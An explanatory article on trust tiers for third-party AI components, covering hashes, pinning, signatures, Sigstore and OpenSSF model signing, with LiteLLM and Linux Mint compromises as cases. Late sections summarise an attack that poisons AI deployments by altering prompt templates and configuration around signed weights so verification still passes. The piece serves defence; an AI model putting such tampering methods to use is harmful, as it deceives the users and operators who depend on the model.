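# Vendor trust tiers for third-party AI components: signed, hash-verified and unknown suppliers

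## What it means to trust the supplier of an AI component

A trust tier is a group of third-party components that receive the same permissions and checks under a deployment policy. Organisations that deploy AI use these tiers because outside suppliers make most of what they run, including the model, the software that loads it, and often a remote service that handles harder requests. A common scheme has three tiers: "signed" covers files that carry a supplier's cryptographic signature, "hash-verified" covers files whose contents match a published fingerprint, and "unknown" covers suppliers the organisation knows little or nothing about. The tiers measure different things, although their names suggest a single ranking by safety.

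### What an organisation takes from outside

A component is anything from outside that an AI system runs or calls, and its supplier (or vendor) is the person or organisation that publishes it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that seven foreign agencies co-signed, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cuts it into five layers that run from the chips up to the user interface. Trust tiers mostly concern the parts that an organisation downloads or reaches over a network:

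- model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training;
- adapters, small extra sets of weights that adjust a model for one task;
- libraries, the ready-made code that other programs build on;
- containers, which pack a program together with everything it needs to run;
- tool servers, programs through which a model looks things up or takes actions;
- hosted models, which stay on the provider's machines and answer over the internet.

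Many organisations could not write out this list for their own systems. At the workshop behind the Plexal and Oxford paper, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey that preceded the workshop, so the figure probably represents 14 people and is weak evidence about industry at large. The paper also lists hosted models, pre-trained models and open-source libraries among several "grey zones" where control and accountability are unclear.

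A company might use an assistant to answer its customers' questions. Routine questions go to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The company uses a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. An inference library loads the weights and computes the answers. Hard questions go to a hosted model from a large provider. A gateway library between the assistant and the two models routes each request and holds the company's API keys, the secret strings that the provider uses to identify and bill the company.

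The gateway is the component to worry about most. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a gateway library, twice that year. The article cites the security firm Socket, which counts about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week and warns that a compromised installation can run alongside provider keys, cloud identities and database connection strings.

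### From the author to the running system

The company never meets the people who write its gateway library. A developer writes a change, a colleague reviews it, and the project's source repository stores it. An automated system called a release pipeline then builds the source code into an artifact, a file that others can download. The pipeline signs the artifact and uploads it to a registry, a service that stores and distributes such files. For Python libraries, this is usually PyPI, the Python Package Index. Mirrors may copy the artifact from there. Finally, someone at the company, or more often an installation script, selects a name and version, downloads the file and runs it.

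An attacker can interfere at any point in the supply chain. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, lists nine such points, with an example for each.

| Point on the path | What an attacker can do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The producer | Publish harmful software under a false description | SpySheriff posed as anti-spyware |
| Writing and review | Push a harmful change as an insider | A SushiSwap contractor redirected cryptocurrency to themself |
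| Source storage | Break into the server that holds the code | An intruder added two malicious changes to PHP |
| Build settings | Build from something other than the stated source | The Great Suspender |
| Build process | Tamper with the build system itself | An implant at SolarWinds altered each build |
| Publication | Upload a file with leaked credentials | Codecov |
| Distribution | Serve altered copies from a mirror | A researcher ran mirrors of popular registries and could have done so |
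| Selection | Offer a package under a similar name | A lookalike of Browserify |
| Use | Exploit a careless installation | Default passwords left in place |

The table describes one component, but the gateway library has dependencies of its own, each with its own authors, pipeline and registry. SLSA calls the dependencies "highly recursive" for this reason. According to PyPI (2026), the first LiteLLM compromise, in March 2026, came about because an exploited dependency, Trivy, had exposed an API token.

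The laboratory that trained the company's open-weight model released it at full precision, but someone else may have made the quantized copy. If so, that person is also a supplier. Quantization changes the numbers in the file, so any hash or signature the laboratory published for the original will not match the copy. The company does not download the hosted model. The provider runs it and returns only the answers.

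### Four questions in one word

When an engineer at the company calls the gateway library "trusted", she may mean that the file arrived unchanged, that she knows who published it, that she knows which source code it was built from and on which system, or that it is safe to run. These claims are separate, and even perfect evidence for one can leave the others unproven. Three cryptographic tools provide most of the evidence for the first two.

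A hash, also called a digest, is a short value of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a formula in a standard maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), turns any input into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The three letters "abc" give a value that begins with ba7816bf, and a forty-gigabyte model file gives a value of the same length. Any change to the input will, with very high probability, produce a different value. Some files must share a hash, because there are many more possible files than the 2^256 possible values, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do, or to construct a file that matches a hash chosen beforehand. So a person who has the right hash can recognise the right file wherever it comes from. But a hash doesn't identify who supplied the file, and an attacker can just as easily compute one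 for a malicious file.

A key pair is two mathematically related values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. A key doesn't identify its owner, so someone has to link it to a person, a company or a build system. PyPI illustrates the difference with the statements "Alice signed for foo" and "Key 0x1234... signed for foo". Only the first identifies who is responsible, and if the link between Alice and the key is wrong, a valid signature will be attributed to the wrong person.

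To sign a file, the supplier's software hashes it, uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and sends the signature with the file. As IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes, the recipient uses the public key to recover the hash from the signature, hashes the file again, and compares the two hashes. Some algorithms check an equation instead of recovering the hash, to the same effect. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signatory cannot easily disown it later.

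In practice, "the claimed signatory" means whoever could use the private key at the time. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a valid signature as proof of access to an identity when the package was built. That access can be stolen, as it was in October 2026, when an attacker who had taken LiteLLM engineers' access tokens used the project's own release pipeline to build and sign a malicious version (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*).

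A file's provenance consists of its source, build system and inputs, which have to be recorded, preferably by the release pipeline itself. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, such as which build process produced it. ONNX, a project whose library handles a common file format for models, tells users that verifying the attestation on one of its releases shows that the file is unmodified, that the project's own build system built and published it, that the publisher matches the project's repository, and that the signature is in a public log. ONNX rightly does not claim that this shows the file is safe.

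None of this evidence shows whether the file is safe to run. A supplier can correctly sign a library and deliver it intact even if it contains a serious flaw the supplier missed or malware the supplier put there. SLSA states that it does not directly address malicious producers, though for open-source software it can force bad behaviour into code that others can read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes and signatures for training data verify only that the data matches its source, so they miss any changes made before publishing. It refers readers back to that passage when it recommends the same methods for models. To find out whether a component is safe, a company has to test it, scan it and read it where possible, and it also has to limit the harm the component could do.

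### Three tiers, two scales

The tiers resemble older rules in application control, the practice of letting a computer run only approved programs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts rules that identify those programs by hash, publisher certificate or protected file location. It rejects rules based on file names, which anyone can change, and advises organisations to block unknown software. Microsoft, in slides about its AppLocker tool, pairs publisher rules with signed files and hash rules with unsigned ones. An administrator therefore uses the hash when there is no signature, which may be why "hash-verified" ranks one tier below "signed".

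But trust tiers leave out a step from application control. The Australian procedure first identifies the approved applications and then sets the rules. The hash or certificate is only used to recognise a program that someone has already decided to allow. A policy that promotes a component because it has a signature skips that decision.

"Signed" and "hash-verified" describe the evidence that comes with a file. A supplier is "unknown" if the organisation has no reason, from past dealings, reputation or a contract, to expect honest and competent work from it. An organisation can have evidence about a file without having a reason to trust its supplier, or the reverse. The Australian guidance on AI separately recommends using reputable sources and verifying what arrives.

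A valid signature can come from a stranger. The certificate authority behind PyPI's attestations issues a short-lived signing certificate to anyone who presents a valid login token from a recognised identity provider, and a week-old account can hold such a token just as a national laboratory can. PyPI's documentation gives the example of a release of a package called sampleproject with an attestation from "pypa/evil-sampleproject". The signature would verify, but the user should be alarmed that a different identity signed the earlier releases.

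Even well-known suppliers may offer little beyond a hash. LiteLLM, one of the most popular gateway libraries in the world, adopted trusted publishing only after the March compromise. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts releases from a named build workflow instead of relying on a stored password or token. PyPI requires trusted publishing for attestations, as *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains, so LiteLLM had no attestations there until it made the change. Its users could check hashes, but the malicious March uploads had valid ones, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out.

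Sometimes the evidence is missing only because of the tools a supplier chose. One developer in the forum thread *New OIDC providers for Trusted Publishing* describes signing every package and posting the signatures on a separate website. The developer does this because PyPI no longer accepts signatures that publishers supply themselves and does not support the project's code host for trusted publishing. An automated check of PyPI alone would class these packages as unsigned.

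A single ladder of trust tiers is easy to automate. A program can detect a signature in milliseconds, whereas a person needs time to judge a supplier, and a crude rule that runs on every download may work better than a subtle one that nobody applies. But the ladder also has to rank a stranger's signed adapter against a respected laboratory's weights that have only a hash. If the policy ranks the adapter higher, any attacker can reach the top tier with free tools. Ranking the weights higher means ranking suppliers, so "signed" no longer describes how the policy assigns its tiers.

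The support assistant runs into this at once. Suppose its four components look like this:

| Component | Standing of the supplier | Evidence the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized model | An unfamiliar account that converted a well-known laboratory's weights | A hash on the registry's page |
| Inference library | A long-established open-source project | A signature and a build attestation |
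| Gateway library | A popular project with a company behind it | A signature and a build attestation |
| Hosted model | A large provider under contract | No file to check |

Only the two libraries fit clearly into one tier. The quantized model fits both "hash-verified" and "unknown", and the policy will treat it quite differently depending on which label the script tests first. The hosted model fits none of the tiers. The company can test its answers but has no file to hash. According to the Plexal and Oxford paper, customers of such services also have limited oversight of the training data, the model's behaviour and the underlying infrastructure. The company can examine the provider's security practices and write terms such as audit rights into the contract, both of which the Australian guidance recommends. Trust in that component depends almost entirely on the supplier's standing.

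## What a matching hash proves

The support assistant's other three components arrive as files, so the company can hash each one before using it. It computes the file's digest, compares it with a reference value it already holds, and rejects the file if the two differ. A match shows, beyond practical doubt, that the file is byte for byte the same as the one used to compute the reference value. The check's reliability therefore depends on who computed that value, from which copy, and who could have changed it since.

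### What an attacker would have to compute

To get a malicious file past the comparison without changing the reference digest, an attacker needs two different files with the same digest. How hard this is depends on whether the attacker can choose both files.

Suppose someone breaks into a mirror that carries the inference library. The company's reference digest comes from the genuine file, so the intruder has to construct a different file with the same digest, called a second preimage. With an ideal 256-bit hash, this takes about 2^256 attempts. SHA-256 is slightly weaker for long files. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives its strength as 256 − L(M) bits, where L(M) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A one-terabyte file has about 2^34 blocks, which leaves roughly 2^222 attempts, still far more than anyone can make.

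A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can make both files itself. It only needs a collision, meaning any two files that share a digest. It could then show the company's reviewers a harmless file, wait until they had recorded its digest, and deliver a harmful file that matches it. Each new file might match any earlier one, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, and with SHA-256 a match becomes likely after about 2^128 files. The attack is impractical because a machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need about ten trillion years to reach that number.

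Older hash functions give less protection against this supplier. Finding a SHA-1 collision should take 2^80 operations, but in 2005 NIST accepted that an attack taking about 2^63 was practical. NIST added that the attack mainly affects cases where one party prepares a message and another signs it. It disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013, although SHA-1's second-preimage strength remains 160 − L(M) bits.

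People often confuse the two properties. Collisions are easy to find in MD5, a still older function, but an outsider who had no hand in the genuine file would need a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one. The blog post *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* therefore understates the difficulty when it claims that it would not be hard to make a malicious disk image with the same MD5 digest as the genuine one. Its advice to switch to SHA-256 is still right, since a company can rarely be sure that its supplier did not prepare two files with the same digest.

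### Where the reference value comes from

Attackers usually target the reference value instead. On 20 February 2016, intruders broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular operating system, and pointed its download links at a version with a backdoor. According to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, they also changed the checksum on the site, so the malicious image passed the check. Anyone who compared the file with the altered checksum was falsely reassured. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint* reports that hundreds of people downloaded the image.

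The company is in the same position with its quantized model if it reads the hash from the registry page that offers the file. Python packages have a similar weakness. PyPI puts a hash in each download link, and pip, the standard installer, uses it to detect damaged downloads. pip's *Secure installs* calls that hash "not a useful guard against tampering", because it comes from the same remote server as the file. The developer hanouticelina (2025) wrote a command that compares local copies of models with the checksums on Hugging Face, a large public registry. The command can catch a file altered on the company's own disk, but if an attacker has replaced the file on the registry, the checksum there will match the replacement.

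The company can instead compute and store a file's digest when it first downloads the file. If someone later replaces the file on the registry, the digests won't match. But the first copy goes unchecked. An engineer who first recorded LiteLLM's digests while a malicious March version was on PyPI would have stored the malware's digest, and every later check would have passed.

A company can keep these recorded digests in a lockfile, a file in its own source repository that lists each dependency with its exact version and, ideally, its hash. Every machine then uses the same reference, and changing it requires a visible edit that a colleague can refuse. An attacker who controls the registry would also have to get that edit approved. This may not be very hard, because the colleague sees one 64-character string replace another and can't tell from either whether the new file is safe. The review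 only helps if she examines the release itself.

A digest gives the strongest protection when it comes through a separate channel, such as a contract document or a call to a known contact at the supplier, because an attacker then has to compromise both the download and the channel. Two websites that share an administrator's password are not separate channels. Linux Mint's mirrors carried a signed list of SHA-256 digests, which was better than the checksum on its website. The attackers had not obtained the developers' keys, but the download page did not mention the signature.

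### A model directory with three files

A model usually comes as a directory. Suppose the quantized model has a file of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer file, which specifies how to cut text into the pieces that the model processes. The company hashes each file, writes the three names and digests into a list in a fixed order, and then hashes the list. One value now covers the whole directory. In this example the digests are invented and shortened, and somebody has changed one byte of the configuration file:

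| Item | Recorded digest | Digest after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 5e1c… | 5e1c… | Match |
| config.json | a407… | 93bd… | Mismatch |
| tokenizer.json | 0fd2… | 0fd2… | Match |
| List rebuilt from the three files | c86a… | 71e9… | Mismatch |

The mismatch for config.json shows which file changed. An attacker who can also edit the list could replace a407… with 93bd… so that all three files match. The list's own digest would still not match the recorded c86a…, so the company can safely store the list beside the files as long as it keeps the recorded digest somewhere the attacker can't reach.

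A program that checks only the three files on the list will still report success if someone adds a fourth, such as a script that the loading software will run. The program also has to compare the contents of the directory with the list. The command that hanouticelina wrote does this by looking for files that are missing from either one.

### Names that can move

Many deployment scripts identify a component by name rather than by hash, such as version 1.2 of a library, the main branch of a model repository, or a container with the tag "latest". A record links each name to its content, and whoever controls that record can link the name to different content. A branch is designed to follow the newest change, and anyone with permission to publish a container can usually move its tag. Version numbers are more stable on PyPI, which doesn't let a publisher replace a file under the same filename,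 but a private registry or a compromised mirror may not follow that rule.

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version or, more strictly, to one exact hash. Only a pinned hash still identifies the same file if the record changes.

For Python libraries, pip has a hash-checking mode. The company lists each package in a requirements file with an exact version and one or more SHA-256 digests. Several digests may be necessary because one version often includes different files for different platforms. Once one package has a digest, pip requires one for every other package and for all their dependencies, and it stops with an error if any is missing. Without this rule, an attacker could deliver malicious code through a package that has no digest.

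The mode has several gaps:

- Since version 26.2, an option lets users turn off the all-or-nothing rule, after which pip checks only the packages that have digests.
- For packages listed by web address, pip accepts an MD5 digest in the address, for legacy reasons, although it rejects MD5 elsewhere.
- When pip reuses a package that it built earlier from source, it checks the recorded hash of the source archive. Someone who can write to the cache could therefore alter the built package.
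- Some older installation commands bypass pip and download missing dependencies unchecked.

Installing from source also runs the supplier's code during the build, so pip's documentation recommends refusing source packages. The blog post *Use “pip install” safely* combines that refusal with mandatory hashes and an option that stops pip from fetching dependencies missing from the requirements file. uv, a newer installer, checks the hashes it finds and ignores missing ones unless the user turns on strict mode.

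For models on Hugging Face, the nearest equivalent is to pin the repository to a commit, one recorded state of all its files. The commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files' digests, much like the hash of the list above. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from an older release of its download tool, accepts a branch, a tag or a 40-digit commit identifier, and uses the default branch if the user gives none. A script that omits the commit may therefore load a different model later.

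Even with a commit, the ordinary download function in that release checks only the received file's size and doesn't compute a digest, so an altered file of the right length would pass if the server sent one. The commit identifier and the identifiers of small files, such as configurations and scripts, also depend on SHA-1, while large weight files get SHA-256. SHA-1 is adequate against an outsider, but weaker against an uploader who prepares two versions with the same hash in advance. The company can close both gaps by keeping its own SHA-256 list and checking the files against it after download.

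### What it costs to hash a large model

Hashing requires reading every byte, so the time grows with the size of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 gigabytes. The paper's processor tests ran on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO. Ordinary SHA-256 can't spread the work for one file across many cores, because each step needs the result of the one before.

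Sentry moves hashing to the GPU, the chip that runs the model. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, forming a Merkle tree. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, the fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The top figure comes from GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. For SHA-256, the gain across all designs was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times the CPU's speed on GPT2-XL. Some of the gain may come from the tree rather than the GPU, since the comparison was with ordinary hashing on the CPU.

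The largest model in these tests is small by current standards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a processor needs several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model with SHA-256, and tens of minutes for one near a terabyte. The paper also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. The two estimates do not quite agree, because the second works out at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, or roughly a minute for 100 gigabytes.

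Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs claim their GPU method cuts minutes to seconds and needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second claim can only hold for weights already in the GPU's memory, because moving one gigabyte from main memory takes about 30 milliseconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they give for that link.

The check is still worth running for the support assistant, since hashing a 40-gigabyte model takes 15 to 30 seconds at the rates above and happens once per download. GPU hashing is more useful to an operator who wants to check models every time they load, on many machines. That operator needs a reference value other than the hash on a registry page, because a Merkle tree gives a different digest from ordinary SHA-256. Sentry hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, so its model check does not cover the configuration file, the tokenizer, or any code that ran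 while the file was loading.

### Between the check and the load

If a program hashes a file and loads it a few minutes later, anyone who can write to the disk in between can replace the file after it has passed the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara point out that the gap remains after the weights leave the disk, because an attacker with access to GPU memory or the connection to it could alter them after the processor has checked them.

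Their own sample code reads the model file, hashes it, and then opens the file from disk again to load it, so the loaded contents may differ from what was hashed. It also marks the model as verified once it has computed a digest, without comparing that digest with a reference, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. The listing is simplified, but a company that copied it as printed could accept any file.

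The simplest fix is to read the file once, then hash and load the same bytes. A company can also copy approved files to storage that the running system cannot write to. Sentry further narrows the gap between hashing and use by hashing the weights where the model will use them. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own verification software is secure, and an intruder who controls the machine could turn the check off.

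### When the supplier publishes an update

Pinning protected some LiteLLM users in March 2026 because their installations kept requesting an earlier file. If they had pinned a malicious file, their installations would have kept requesting that one instead. A matching hash confirms that a file is the one the user pinned, but doesn't show whether it is safe.

When a component is updated, a hash check can't distinguish a security fix from malware, because neither digest is in the lockfile and the check rejects both. If the company refuses every change, it keeps all the flaws in the old version. If a tool automatically fetches each new release and writes its digest into the lockfile, the next check will pass whatever the supplier's account published. A hold period gives other people time to find a bad release first, but someone still has to decide afterwards whether to accept the new file.

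## What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key or account approved a particular set of files. A company that relies on hashes has to approve every new file itself, whereas with signatures it can approve a supplier once and accept whatever that supplier signs later. The company still has to know which files each signature covers and reject signatures from anyone else.

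NVIDIA and IBM sign models using OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS works for models of any type and size. The format keeps the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model.

### Signing a model directory

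Suppose the account that published the support assistant's quantized model decides to sign its directory of three files. The signing program then does the following:

1. It hashes every file, for example with SHA-256. It can cut a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a list called the manifest, in a fixed form so that the same files always produce the same list.
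3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one file, the bundle, which the publisher uploads next to the model.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the bundle as three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and the outer layer adds a public key or certificate. The program signs only the short manifest, so nearly all the work for a forty-gigabyte model is hashing.

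*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tells users to check the signer's identity against their own policy before they check the model's files. The verification program then checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again, and confirms that every digest matches the one in the manifest. In Red Hat's example, a user signs a copy of IBM's Granite model and then deletes the configuration file. Verification fails even though the weights haven't changed.

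A single signature over the whole manifest also guards against mismatched files. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and both signatures would be valid even though the publisher never meant the two files to work together.

Red Hat also argues that signing a model as one large package is wasteful, because a small edit forces the publisher to sign and distribute everything again. With OMS, an edit to the configuration file still invalidates the signature, so the publisher has to sign a new manifest, but doesn't have to redistribute the weights.

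### Bare keys and certificates

OMS lets the publisher choose how to manage the signing key. The simplest choice is a bare key pair.

The bundle contains a copy of the public key, but the company shouldn't rely on that copy. An attacker who replaces the model can also replace the manifest, the signature and the key, and then everything in the bundle will match. Linux Mint's users had this problem when intruders changed the checksum along with the download. The company needs to get the key through a channel the attacker doesn't control. It has to do this once for each publisher, whereas it would have to get a hash this way for each file.

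A bare key has no expiry date, so a thief can use it until people stop accepting it. The signing tool also works with hardware devices that hold the private key. These make the key harder to copy, but someone who can send requests to the device can still get a signature. The SolarWinds attackers altered the build, and SolarWinds' own process then signed the result, so the attack doesn't quite fit CoSAI's use of it as an example of what happens when a signing key leaks.

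A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a name. A certificate authority signs it, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate, forming a chain that ends at a root certificate. The company stores the root and checks every link. The publisher can move to a new signing key without contacting its users, as long as the new certificate leads back to the same root. With a self-signed certificate, the key's owner vouches for its own name, so the company gets no more assurance than from a bare key.

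NVIDIA uses certificates for the models in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the certificate from NGC's own servers just before verifying. An attacker who controlled those servers could offer a forged model with a matching certificate. It is safer to fetch the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA in some other way, and keep it. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool when installing it, which is sensible because a tampered verifier could approve any model.

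### Keyless signing

Keyless signing does use a key, but only for long enough to sign one model. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs the services that make this possible, and it recommends the method as the default for models. Sigstore's *Security model* sets out the main steps:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. A release pipeline can log in as itself. The provider issues a token that states who logged in.
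2. The signing program generates a new key pair in memory.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate. The certificate links the public key to the login identity and to the issuer, meaning the provider that vouched for that identity.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which it never writes to disk.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate along with the time.

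The publisher then has no long-term key to protect. When a company verifies the model a year later, the certificate will have long expired, so the company uses the log's timestamp to confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but not quietly edit. Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, as Sentry does with blocks of weights. To prove that a signature is in the log, Rekor supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, and the verifier uses these to recompute the tree's final hash, the root. For a log with a billion entries, this takes about 30 hashes. Rekor regularly signs the root with a timestamp, so anyone who has kept an earlier signed root can detect a later change to an old entry. Sigstore acknowledges that Rekor's operator could fake a timestamp much more easily over a short period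 than over a long one.

Monitoring the log can reveal that someone has signed with a stolen identity, but it can't prevent the signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it suggests that monitoring prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The insider can still release one, though the company will find out if it is monitoring the log. *Security model* is more careful, warning that Fulcio doesn't monitor its certificate log for misuse and that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go undetected if no outsider is watching either.

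Checking the log for unauthorized signatures falls mainly to suppliers, because only the supplier knows which signatures it meant to make. A customer who sees an entry under the supplier's name can't tell whether an employee or an intruder created it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, advises model signers to watch the log for their own identity and describes an automated monitor as still in development.

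### Whose signature it is

Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. An attacker could download a model, alter the weights, sign the result and upload it. The signature would match the files, the certificate would come from Fulcio, and the transparency log would contain the entry. Someone verifying the model can reject it only if they know whose signature to expect.

IBM's *Signature verification* shows how to specify this for the Granite models. The user's command gives the directory, the signature file, the expected identity (an IBM address for Granite) and the expected issuer (IBM's own login service). Suppose a company has to decide about five copies of a Granite model:

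| Who signed the copy | A check that accepts any valid signature | A check that names IBM's address and login service |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Accepts | Accepts |
| An attacker with a free account | Accepts | Rejects |
| An attacker whose certificate shows IBM's address but a different issuer | Accepts | Rejects |
| An attacker who has taken over IBM's signing account | Accepts | Accepts |
| IBM, but someone changed a file afterwards | Rejects | Rejects |

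A check that accepts any valid signature detects only changes made after signing, and an attacker can avoid it by signing the component again after changing it.

The third row is the reason for naming the issuer. An identity is only text that a login service has vouched for, and a careless service might let users claim an address without proving they own it. Sigstore reduces this risk by accepting tokens only from providers it trusts, but a company that names the issuer need not rely on the weakest of them. hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, signs a model through GitHub and notes that verification fails if the user names Google instead.

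When a pipeline signs a component, the signing identity describes the pipeline. For GitHub's build service, this identity includes the organisation, repository, workflow file and branch. A company that accepts any signature from the organisation would also accept one from a forgotten test repository, so it should require the full identity where it can.

The signing tool has no default setting for verification, because whom to trust depends on the user. This is sensible, but users still have to find the right identity. If they copy it from the page that offers the model, an attacker who controls the page can supply a different one.

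The expected signer may not be the model's developer. Google (2025) describes signatures as a way to verify that an application uses exactly the model that its developers created, which works only if the developers signed it themselves before anyone else could change it. NVIDIA's example of a signed model in NGC is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, so NVIDIA's signature there shows which files NVIDIA published. Similarly, a signature on the support assistant's quantized model would identify the account that converted it, but the company would still have only the account holder's claim that the weights came from the laboratory.

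CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, on the grounds that nobody can pass off a model as the work of a producer who signs everything. But a signature doesn't stop anyone from copying the producer's files, removing the signature, and signing them under a new name.

### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in the manifest. By default, the signing tool leaves out files that belong to Git, which tracks changes in a repository. Sigstore's documentation also shows how to leave out others, such as the file that describes the model. IBM's verification command skips one more Git settings file. These omissions are mostly harmless, but it isn't safe to leave out a file that affects the model's answers.

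Model weights are deployed with many other files. A prompt template arranges the user's question before the model receives it, a script may edit the answer, and configuration files control both. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied deployments of fifteen models in which these files could change. They found that someone could alter what users saw without touching the weights, and that verification still passed if only the weights, containers or packages were signed.

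The paper proposes signing the entire release, including the templates, scripts and configuration, and verifying all of it when the model runs. According to the paper, this prevents the attack "by construction", but people rarely do it on open model sites, where they treat templates and configuration as code to edit freely.

Any change to a signed file causes a signature mismatch, but the protection this gives depends on who signs. The study's attacker is a developer who republishes a harmless model with altered files around it. That developer could sign the whole altered release, and a company that accepted any valid signature would run it. Signing the full release helps when the company also requires the signature to be the original publisher's.

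An OMS signature covers every file in the model's directory except Git files and any files the signer excludes. But the support assistant's prompt template may not be in that directory. If the company's engineers keep it with the assistant's code, the model publisher's signature can't cover it, and the company has to sign or hash it separately.

The verifier can create a similar gap. CoSAI allows users to check only the files they need, which saves time when a publisher offers the same weights in several formats. If the loading software later picks up an unchecked file, the earlier check does not cover it.

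### Accepting the next version

Suppose the laboratory finds a fault in its tokenizer and releases a corrected model. A company that pinned the old hashes will reject the new files until someone records the new hashes. If the company instead requires the laboratory's signature, it can accept the correction at once. It can tell from the signature who approved the new files, which it can't tell from a hash alone, and its rule doesn't need to change between releases.

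The same rule would accept a malicious release if an attacker gained control of the laboratory's signing account, because a rule that names a signer permits any file the signer approves. A pinned SHA-256 digest permits only one file in practice. In the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, the attacker used the project's own release pipeline to sign a malicious version. Stealing a signer's identity becomes more useful to attackers as customers rely on it more.

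Signatures also stay valid on old releases. The OMS manifest contains paths and digests, but its designers have left details such as the model's version for future additions. A dishonest mirror could therefore serve an older model with a known flaw when a user requests the newest one, and the publisher's signature would still verify. The mirror might even serve a different model from the same publisher.

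A company can avoid most of this by using both signatures and hashes. It considers an update only if the expected publisher signed it, examines the release, and then pins its hash. Someone who steals the signer's account then can't get a malicious file installed unless it passes the review. However, security fixes must also wait for the review, and the company needs a separate way to withdraw trust from a signer.

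### The Coalition for Secure AI's three levels

CoSAI's paper treats a signature as a way to make claims. Each claim has the form "model X has some property, as attested by identity A". The property might be a digest, the process that produced the model, or a score on a test. The user decides whether to trust A, checks that A really signed the claim, and only then relies on it. From this the paper builds three levels of maturity, which are easier to follow with the quantized model as an example:

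| Level | What the signatures cover | Example for the quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, linked to the identity of their creator | The converter signs the digests of the three files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The model's links to other models and components | The converter's signature refers to the laboratory's signed original |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Detailed records of how the model was made, its properties and its compliance | The converter signs a record of the method and test scores, and the company's policy checks it automatically |

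The levels describe how much a supplier records and how far a company can automate its checks. They don't measure the model's quality. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A supplier can also sign a false test score.

At the second level, the support assistant's company would learn which original the converter claims to have used. It couldn't confirm the claim by comparing hashes, because quantization changes the weights. It would have to repeat the conversion and get identical files, or rely on a build attestation from a system it trusts more than the converter.

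CoSAI expects users to reduce their trust in anyone found to have made a false claim. This gives an established laboratory a reason to be honest, since it has a reputation to lose, but does little to deter someone with a new account who can easily open another.

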